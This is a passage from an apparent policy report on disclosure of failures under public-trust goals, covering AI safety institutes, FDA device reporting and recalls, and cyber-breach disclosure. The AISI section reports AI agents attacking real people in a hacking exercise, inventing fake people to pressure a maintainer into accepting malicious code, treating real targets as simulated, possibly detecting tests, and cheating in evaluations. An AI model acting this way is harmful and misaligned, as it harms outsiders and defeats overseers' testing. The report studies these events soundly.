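In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that they feared internal and external communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors, so it did not end that work.

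The episode cannot show whether trust goals discourage disclosure. OpenAI is not responsible for meeting any government's trust goal, and neither side has mentioned a survey of public confidence. If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals were over the handling of information. If the researchers are right, the motive could have been commercial, legal or reputational, and outsiders have no documents that would settle it.

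Whichever account is true, an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator, and cannot find out what he did wrong, may say less. In the formula for the benefits ministry, this would lower the chance of exposure and make hiding a failure more attractive. But the letter records a fear, and nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would protect both sides better than judging each case afterwards.

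### A government institute reports its own failure

Several governments have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of a serious failure in one of its own tests, even though it belongs to the department that campaigns for faster adoption of AI. If that campaign discouraged disclosure, AISI would be a likely place to see the effect.

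AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. AISI had given the agents open internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

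Blame avoidance theory would predict that AISI would blame the models, and it partly did, but it also blamed itself. Some task instructions were wrong, so the agent believed that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

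In October AISI (2026) investigated the model's behaviour further. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic did its own analysis, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been able to tell they were being tested. AISI published the disagreement even though it relies on Anthropic for access to its models.

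AISI's disclosure is evidence against the hypothesis that officials who want public confidence will hide failures, but several things made disclosure easier than usual. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public platform where programmers share code, and the maintainer and at least one other person had already seen the malicious code. AISI also had to contact GitHub to clean up. The chance of exposure was therefore high, which favours disclosure under the ministry's formula. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach shortly before, so AISI was not the first to admit such a failure.

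AISI's job also made the episode easier to disclose, as Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict. AISI could present the episode as a discovery, and it wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour" it exists to uncover.

AISI disclosed errors that it could have left out of the report. GitHub's users could see the fake accounts, but they could not see the faulty instructions or know that AISI had failed to revisit a decision about internet access, so fear of exposure does not easily explain why AISI disclosed those errors. AISI did add some reassurance, calling itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and describing the setting as "a controlled evaluation". The second description fits poorly, because agents had been contacting strangers over the live internet for days.

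AISI has published other unfavourable results, including a September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, and a July report of cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The published results do not show how many others stayed private. They also concern American companies' products, so they do little to embarrass British ministers. An unfavourable result about a system the British government had bought for its own staff would be a harder test of AISI's willingness to publish.

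### Canada's evaluations and its planned label

In the part of its strategy meant to foster trust, the Government of Canada promises "transparent evaluations" of AI models by the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The strategy does not specify whether "transparent" means that the institute will publish its methods, its results or both. Its chapter on safety does not cite any evaluation that the institute has already published, favourable or unfavourable.

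| | Who runs the test | Who holds the data | Who can cut or delay | Who publishes | Where a wish to protect confidence could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer | The developer | Choice of tests; wording |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, with access for METR | Anthropic can redact but not veto | METR | Redactions; fear of losing access |
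| OpenAI's four assessors | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | The assessors | Scope; redactions; timing |
| UK institute's own tests | The institute | The institute | The institute, as part of a ministry | The institute | Pressure from ministers; developers' cooperation |
| Canadian institute | The institute | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Any of these steps |

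The British case suggests that an institute can publish unfavourable results from inside a ministry that promotes AI, so Canada may not need to make its institute independent. But the Canadian institute's first unfavourable result about a Canadian company that the government buys from or partly owns will be better evidence of this than its results about American models.

The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification raises a similar problem. The strategy's only sentence about it says that it will help Canadians identify trustworthy products. The strategy does not mention what happens when a product fails or the certifier withdraws a certificate.

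Suppose 100 products are on the market, the makers of 40 apply for the label, and 30 of those products pass. If the certifier publishes only the passes, buyers see 70 products without a label. Ten of these failed and nobody tested the other 60, so an unlabelled product picked at random has a one in seven chance of having failed. Buyers can't tell the failed products from those whose makers never applied. If the certifier published the list of applicants in advance, buyers could identify the ten failures by checking which products on it had no label.

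O'Neill's standard is that an audit is worth having only if it can reveal untrustworthiness. A label that records only passes only partly meets this standard. Buyers still learn something about the 30 products that have it, but an official who wanted the scheme to raise confidence could point to a growing number of certificates without mentioning the refusals.

International rules for certifiers do not ensure that existing buyers learn when a product loses its certification. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certifier that withdraws a certificate to correct its public information so that nobody thinks the product is still certified. The certifier could comply by deleting the product from a list without announcing the change. A housing office that bought the product two years earlier would have no reason to check the list again.

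Companies might not apply for a voluntary label if the certifier published every refusal. The certifier could reduce that risk by giving applicants time to fix a defect before it publishes a refusal. The case for keeping withdrawals secret is much weaker, because by then people are using the product and may have chosen it for its label.

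## Medical devices: mandatory reports and recalls

American makers of medical devices have long had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about dangerous faults, even those that have not hurt anyone. Most AI developers have no such duty. The public can read most of the device reports, but many arrive late, and the rules work better for equipment that breaks than for software that gives wrong answers.

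### From a fault to a public report

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, stops working, and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital does not have to report this near miss. If the nurse complains to the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to keep the complaint on file and decide whether to tell the FDA. It must report the malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

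The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to send a report, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent a serious risk to public health. The period starts when an employee learns enough to suspect that the event is reportable. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it would normally tell only the manufacturer.

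The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) and uses them to decide whether to issue warnings or take other action. Doctors and patients can also send reports, but more than 95% come from manufacturers (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The FDA therefore relies mainly on the companies that the reports could harm most.

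### What the legal duty achieved

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how often manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. For every initial report between September 2019 and December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The 4,432,548 reports, about 3,600 a day, came from 3,028 manufacturers.

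| Time from awareness to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

At least 13.6% of the reports were late. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of these had no valid date and may have been on time. The true share could be anywhere from 13.6% to 29%, or higher if some manufacturers entered false dates to look punctual. The study also cannot measure all underreporting, because the database does not include reports that manufacturers never sent.

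Even so, the reporting duty produced much information that news coverage would have missed. About 2.9 million of the reports concerned malfunctions, whereas the news-based AI Incident Database has fewer than 1,600 records. Manufacturers were also late less often when the harm was worse. About 7% of their death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports.

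Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of all late reports (Becton Dickinson (BD) 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%). These are large companies that file many reports, so the figures do not show what proportion of each company's reports were late. Most reports from the industry arrived on time, which suggests that the deadline is realistic.

Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer sent punctual reports steadily, then submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events study says* (2025) that such patterns suggest manufacturers "might be sitting on this information", though perhaps "not in a nefarious way". The company may have held the reports back until the recall,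 when it had little to lose by filing them, or the recall may have led its staff to search old records.

BD told MedTech Dive that, after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018, and that its late reports came from this review, not from complaints it had delayed reporting. If so, about a quarter of the late reports in the study exist because BD checked its old records, and a company that never did this would appear to report more promptly.

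Philips is harder to excuse. In 2021 it recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters to companies that report late, follow up with penalties, and perhaps publish the companies' names. They warn that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate late reports. Both the penalty for a late report and the chance of incurring it seem to have been small.

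### Who decides on a recall

The manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a device, so nearly all recalls are formally voluntary. The FDA orders a recall only in rare cases, when a company fails to act on a device that endangers health (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

A company that makes a "voluntary" recall is still under legal pressure. Under FDA rules, a company's action counts as a recall only if the agency considers the product illegal and would otherwise take legal action, such as seizing it. A manufacturer must also tell the FDA when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, so it cannot lawfully carry out such a recall in secret.

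The FDA then puts the recall into one of three classes. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. In Class III, it is unlikely to cause any harm. (The classes for devices themselves run in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest.) The company therefore mostly controls when a recall begins, but the FDA decides how serious it will sound.

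### Recalls of AI devices

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of these devices in 182 recall events. The researchers counted each device in each numbered recall separately, so one fault can produce several events.

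The recall rate for AI devices is fairly low. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. But most AI devices carry only moderate risk, so we would expect them to have fewer recalls.

Of the recall events for AI devices, 43.4% came in the first year after clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). Under 510(k), a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it does not have to run a new trial in patients. An early recall may mean that the company tested the device poorly or that it found the fault quickly.

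Lee and colleagues suspect poor testing. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those that companies had tested on patient data. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one.

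The difference became much smaller once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty range roughly 2–17%) and a 3.7% chance with one (roughly 1–13%). These ranges largely overlap, so the estimates are only weak evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

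Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events, about ten times as many per device as private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch products too soon. Their testing data fit this idea, since 40% of the recalled devices from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% from established listed companies and 96.9% from smaller listed companies.

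However, a recall is also a disclosure, so having few recalls does not necessarily reflect well on a company. Listed companies made 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests that they had many more users to notice faults. They also risk lawsuits from investors if they hide a serious defect. Private companies may have had fewer defects, or may have found or admitted fewer. The late-reporting study is also inconclusive, because the three companies with the most late reports are all listed, but so are most of the largest device makers.

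Researchers often found no public reports about recalled AI devices. Ren and colleagues searched for each AI device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 691 devices and found MAUDE reports on only 36 of them. They found none for 26 of the 40 recalled devices. The researchers may have failed to match some reports to the right device. Still, manufacturers must have learned of many defects in other ways, such as from their own tests or from complaints that they judged too minor to report.

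Some of these recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes one for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans and another for a probe handle that might crack, although about three-quarters of the recalls involved software. Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. But software design covers much more than an AI model, and none of these studies counts the recalls caused by a model giving wrong answers.

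Recall figures may also miss software problems. A company needs its customers' help to replace a cracked handle, but it can often fix a model with an update. If it treats the update as a routine improvement, no recall appears in the records, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count such updates. This might help explain why companies recalled only 2.1% of the software-only products in Ren and colleagues' study, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software and hardware. The difference may also arise because hardware can break in more ways.

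### When a model is wrong without breaking

The FDA designed its reporting system for physical products such as stents and hip implants. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well the system works for AI. They found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues caution that these may not be the worst products, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

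Many of the reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than for other devices.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter particularly for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another that has different patients. Some of the information companies provided was misleading. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither family blamed the device. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

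The main problem is that each report describes one event, and more complete forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues use the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, and nobody could discover this from a single patient's case.

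Suppose a tool that looks for cancer on scans finds 90% of cancers when the FDA clears it. A group of hospitals then buys new scanners, and the tool's detection rate falls to 85%. If the hospitals see 1,000 patients with cancer a year, missed cancers rise from 100 to 150 a year. No doctor can tell which 50 of the misses are due to the new scanners, and each one looks like an error the tool was always expected to make. The software has not crashed or displayed a warning, so nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

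The benefits ministry's wrong refusals were similar, because each one looked like an ordinary decision until an auditor compared many files.

Other problems may never lead to a complaint. Doctors who find an AI tool useless may ignore it, and they have no duty to tell anyone. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports on software-only products among the 5.1 million that MAUDE received from 2015 to 2019. Such products were less common then and may have been safer than hardware, but with so few reports, many problems probably went unreported.

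Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about major changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also check whether the model treats similar patients alike and performs equally well for different groups.

Manufacturers in Britain must already report adverse trends as well as serious incidents, according to the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*. A trend report could reveal the rise from 100 missed cancers to 150 if the hospitals told the manufacturer which patients later turned out to have cancer.

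Few other sources of evidence could fill the gap. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that, of the AI devices cleared by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three for their effects on outcomes such as deaths and hospital readmissions. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use in January 2025 but has not finalised it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency made finalising this guidance a priority for the following 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Guidance sets out how the FDA interprets the rules, but it cannot create a new duty to report.

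### The reports that the public could not see

From 1997, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. It granted 108 of these exemptions, according to a 2019 statement by the head of its device centre (Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*). Companies still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but the summaries of injuries and malfunctions went into an internal database. MedTech Dive found that this database held more than six million reports by June 2019.

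In 2016 MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while the FDA received almost 10,000 further malfunction reports that the public could not see, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for stapler problems would have found fewer than 1% of the reports. Matt Baretich, an engineer who advises health systems on device safety, did not know that the FDA was holding other reports. He said he might have searched for a problem, found nothing and "thought there was not a problem".

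Even a recent head of the FDA had not heard of the programme. In February 2019, officials showed a panel of the agency's advisers 476 reports from 2017 about a type of pelvic mesh, but did not mention nearly 12,000 others that mesh makers had filed that year under a separate exemption for reports connected with mass lawsuits. The FDA said these contained too little detail to be useful. It later ordered companies to stop selling that type of mesh.

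The FDA announced the closure of the summary programme within about two months of March 2019, when an investigation by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) exposed it. The agency said it had been winding the programme down since 2017, when it began to require a public report of the number of events in each summary. But it still accepted more than 235,000 injury and malfunction reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018, so the publicity probably hastened the closure. The FDA then released the old data. It kept a newer programme that lets companies summarise malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in public reports.

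In November 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) described a new study in *The BMJ*, which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, and that manufacturers had come to rely on it more. In 57% of the summary reports, manufacturers described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11%, they wrongly indicated that the report covered only one event, which led to an undercount of nearly 12,000 events.

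### Confidence, cost, liability and workload

None of this evidence shows that the FDA or the manufacturers withheld reports to protect public confidence in medical devices. The FDA also did not have to meet a confidence target like the one the British police had.

Workload is the best-supported explanation for the exemptions. Shuren wrote that summaries freed staff to look for new and less understood dangers. The newer programme's stated aim was to reduce the burden on companies and agency staff, according to RAPS's *FDA extends malfunction summary reporting program*. This explanation is plausible because thousands of reports arrive every day.

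Workload does not explain why the FDA kept the summaries secret, because it could have published them from the start, as it eventually did in 2019. It may have wanted to protect commercial information or avoid alarming patients, or it may not have thought about the public. The FDA did not give its reason in its statement.

Manufacturers' motives are less clear, and Everhart and colleagues could not determine them. Cost must matter, since BD had to review 2 million records. Liability probably matters too, because a plaintiff's lawyer can find a report in MAUDE, even though under FDA rules it is not an admission that the device caused harm. Some delay may also be innocent, because a company needs time to establish what happened.

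The evidence is mixed on whether companies delayed reports mainly to protect their reputations. If they did, we might expect the most damaging reports to be late most often. Reports of deaths were late only about half as often as reports of malfunctions, although this may be because hiding a death carries the greatest legal risk. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of devices, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. Companies may have more to lose from bad news about a high-risk device, but such events may also take longer to investigate.

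Staff shortages could make the gaps worse. The FDA's device centre laid off about 180 people in February 2025 and later reinstated some of them. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mainly on staff who monitor devices already in use, because manufacturers' fees help pay for the staff who review new devices. By October 2026 the centre was recruiting again, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

Governments should therefore expect gaps in AI incident reports even without a trust goal, and a gap that appears after they set one would not prove that the goal caused it. The goal could still make the gap harder to close. An official who proposed keeping routine failures in an unpublished spreadsheet could honestly say that this would save staff time, without mentioning that it would also protect the trust score.

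## Cybersecurity: disclosing breaches and vulnerabilities

When hackers steal customer records from a company listed in the United States, the company may have to notify the customers, report confidentially to the government and make a filing for investors. The hackers may also announce the breach themselves, a risk that makers of medical devices seldom face.

### Three audiences for one breach

California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002, and every state has had one since 2018. These laws require a company to tell people when someone has obtained sensitive data about them, so they can change a password or freeze their credit.

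Reports to the government are meant to protect other organisations, because an agency that hears of an attack early can warn the next likely targets. An official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said "one organization's detection is another's protection" when introducing a more detailed reporting form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

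Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once a detailed rule is in effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. In June 2026 it was still collecting views at public meetings (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026), and in July it expected to finish in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

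The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy, transport and health care, requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and most were late.

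Listed companies file Form 8-K to tell investors about important events that happen between regular reports. Since December 2023, the form has had a section for cyberattacks, Item 1.05. A company must file under it within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, and must describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business (Morrison Foerster, *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*).

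| | Who receives it | What triggers it | Deadline | What the wider public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach notices | People whose data someone obtained | Access to specified kinds of personal data | Varies; 30 days in California since January 2026 | Often a copy, because some states publish the notices |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | CISA | A serious incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Anonymised findings at most |
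| NIS2 | A national authority | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Only what the authority decides to release |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors | A material incident | Four business days after the company finds it material | The whole filing |

According to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2025), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has reminded companies that harm to their reputation counts when they judge whether an attack is material. Likely reputational damage is therefore a reason to disclose under investor law, but an official pursuing public trust may see it as a reason to keep quiet.

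### What share prices suggest about hidden attacks

A share price is somewhat like a trust score. It depends on what outsiders believe about a company, it cannot reflect failures they don't know about, and boards often use it to judge managers. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) used share prices to study how companies handle attacks that investors cannot see.

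The researchers collected 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until outsiders found out. In the other 86, the company dismissed the attack as immaterial or ignored reports of it. The researchers then measured how much each company's shares rose or fell, after subtracting the overall market's movement.

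| Average | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Change in share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Damage as the company later estimated it, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |
| Severity on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Financial analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

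The falls after voluntary disclosure were small enough to be due to chance, but the falls after exposure were not. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose their milder attacks and withhold the worse ones. Companies followed by fewer analysts also withheld more, as we would expect if managers weigh the risk of exposure.

The researchers then used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a manager discloses an attack. In the model, investors mark down a silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from a hidden attack. A manager discloses an attack only if it would cost the company less than that markdown. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and this cut-off, the cut-off is twice their average, or 1.44%. Hidden attacks cost 3.56% on average, so investors must put the chance that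 the company is hiding an attack at about 1.44/3.56, or 40%.

That figure is rough. It falls to a minimum of 20% without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, and rises to 69% if companies' own damage estimates replace the share prices. It does not mean that companies hide 40% of attacks. It is also not the chance of exposure, so its match with the 40% turning point in the benefits ministry's example is a coincidence.

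The comparison does not show whether investors punish concealment itself, because shares may have fallen further after exposure only because those attacks were worse. Among the 38 companies that published a damage estimate, those that had withheld an attack lost about 2.3% of their value in three days beyond what the damage explained, a borderline significant result. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between companies that hide attacks and those that do not, they found no penalty for withholding. But the adjusted estimate was strongly positive after three days and negative after 30, so it is too unstable to support a firm conclusion. This uncertainty matters to a ministry with a trust goal, because exposure is worse than an admission only if people mind the hiding as well as the failure.

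The study also includes only concealments that failed. If the best-hidden attacks were different, nobody could tell from these data.

Companies usually say that they did not report an attack because it was too minor, but the researchers' summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), suggests that the true reason is probably fear of litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Public confidence does not seem to have been the main motive.

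### Whether breach laws work

Stricter laws seem to reduce concealment. Companies incorporated in states that require notice to the attorney general withheld news of 11.8% of the attacks against them, compared with 19.0% for other companies, although the first figure represents only six cases. A related study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on undisclosed attacks when state law clearly required them to report the attacks.

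Some evidence suggests that notices also help the people who receive them. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft across American states from 2002 to 2009, as one state after another adopted a notification law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The true reduction may have been larger, because a notice can prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

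Lillian Ablon and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 2,000 American adults for the RAND Corporation. Among those who remembered receiving a breach notice, only 11% said they had stopped dealing with the company, and 77% said they were highly satisfied with its response. Some may have stayed because changing banks or insurers is a nuisance, so the survey is better evidence that customers stay than that they trust the company.

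### Faster filings with less in them

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, finds that the SEC's rule made companies more likely to file an 8-K about a breach, so they told the public much sooner after discovering it. Their first filings became shorter and less specific, but they filed follow-ups more often. That may be a reasonable trade-off, since investors can act on an incomplete warning before the details arrive.

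Many companies report cyberattacks under items other than Item 1.05. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to label nearly 300,000 filings by content and found 309 about cyberattacks, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Most of the rest date from before the rule or appeared under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events". Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds of the filings about cyberattacks have still used other items. These companies were not necessarily evading the rule, because in 2024 an SEC official asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for attacks they had found to be material. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig found that filings under Item 8.01 are considerably shorter, as they do not have to meet the same requirements.

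Companies can also be vague in their regular reports. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had already broken in.

The four-day deadline gives companies some room because it runs only from the date when a company decides that an attack was material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, distinguishes that date from the dates when the company identified the attack and when it filed. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but outsiders can seldom tell how long the decision should have taken.

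A deadline that runs from discovery can also tempt companies to misstate when they discovered an incident. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) looks for signs of this in 250 material incidents from 2010 to 2021. The true discovery dates are unobservable, so the study examines when executives and other insiders sold shares. Sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the official discovery date, then returned to normal. Insiders made extra sales before 24% of the incidents, worth about $1 million on average. Sales did not rise similarly at comparable companies that had not suffered an attack.

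Some insiders therefore probably knew of the attack before their company officially discovered it. The suspicious cases tended to be severe and to come from companies facing a reporting deadline. These companies often filed near the end of the time allowed and described their repairs in more detail. Lin and She think they were trying to gain time to fix the damage. High litigation risk and strong internal controls made misreporting less likely.

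Small companies' share prices tend to fall the most after a filing. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 filings under Item 1.05 and found that shares fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market and may have counted some updates on a single attack as separate attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

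### The Uber case

Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in November 2016 about the company's data security, which the FTC had been investigating since an earlier breach. Ten days later, two hackers emailed him to say they had found another way into Uber's systems. They had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

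Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected about the breach. It paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which was meant to reward researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The concealment also put other companies at risk because the hackers remained free. In December they tried to extort money from Lynda.com, a training company owned by LinkedIn.

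The breach stayed secret for a year. Uber appointed Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive in August 2017, and Sullivan sent him a summary of the incident after removing the details about the stolen data. An investigation for Uber's board uncovered the truth, and in November Khosrowshahi made the breach public and dismissed Sullivan.

In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia over its 2016 data breach. Lawyers for Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the breach, argued that paying the hackers protected users' data and that deciding whether to notify anyone was the job of Uber's lawyers. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

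We do not know what prompt disclosure would have cost Uber. Suppose it would have cost $20 million in claims and lost business, compared with the $148 million Uber paid to settle after the breach was exposed. Hiding the breach would then have had a lower expected cost if the chance of exposure was below 20/148, or about 14%. For Sullivan, exposure also meant a criminal record, which no saving to the company could offset. Personal liability can therefore give an official a reason to disclose even when the organisation would save money by staying silent.

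The chance of exposure also increased over time. In 2016 few people at Uber knew the full story, and the hackers had reason to keep quiet. A year later the company had a new leader who had played no part in the concealment and could gain by breaking with the past. Governments change leaders regularly, so a ministry that conceals a failure also relies on future ministers to keep it secret.

### When a delay protects people

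Uber's payment abused a respectable practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. Someone who finds one in software tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a fix, and the two publish the details only after that. Publishing the details earlier would show attackers where to look before users could protect themselves.

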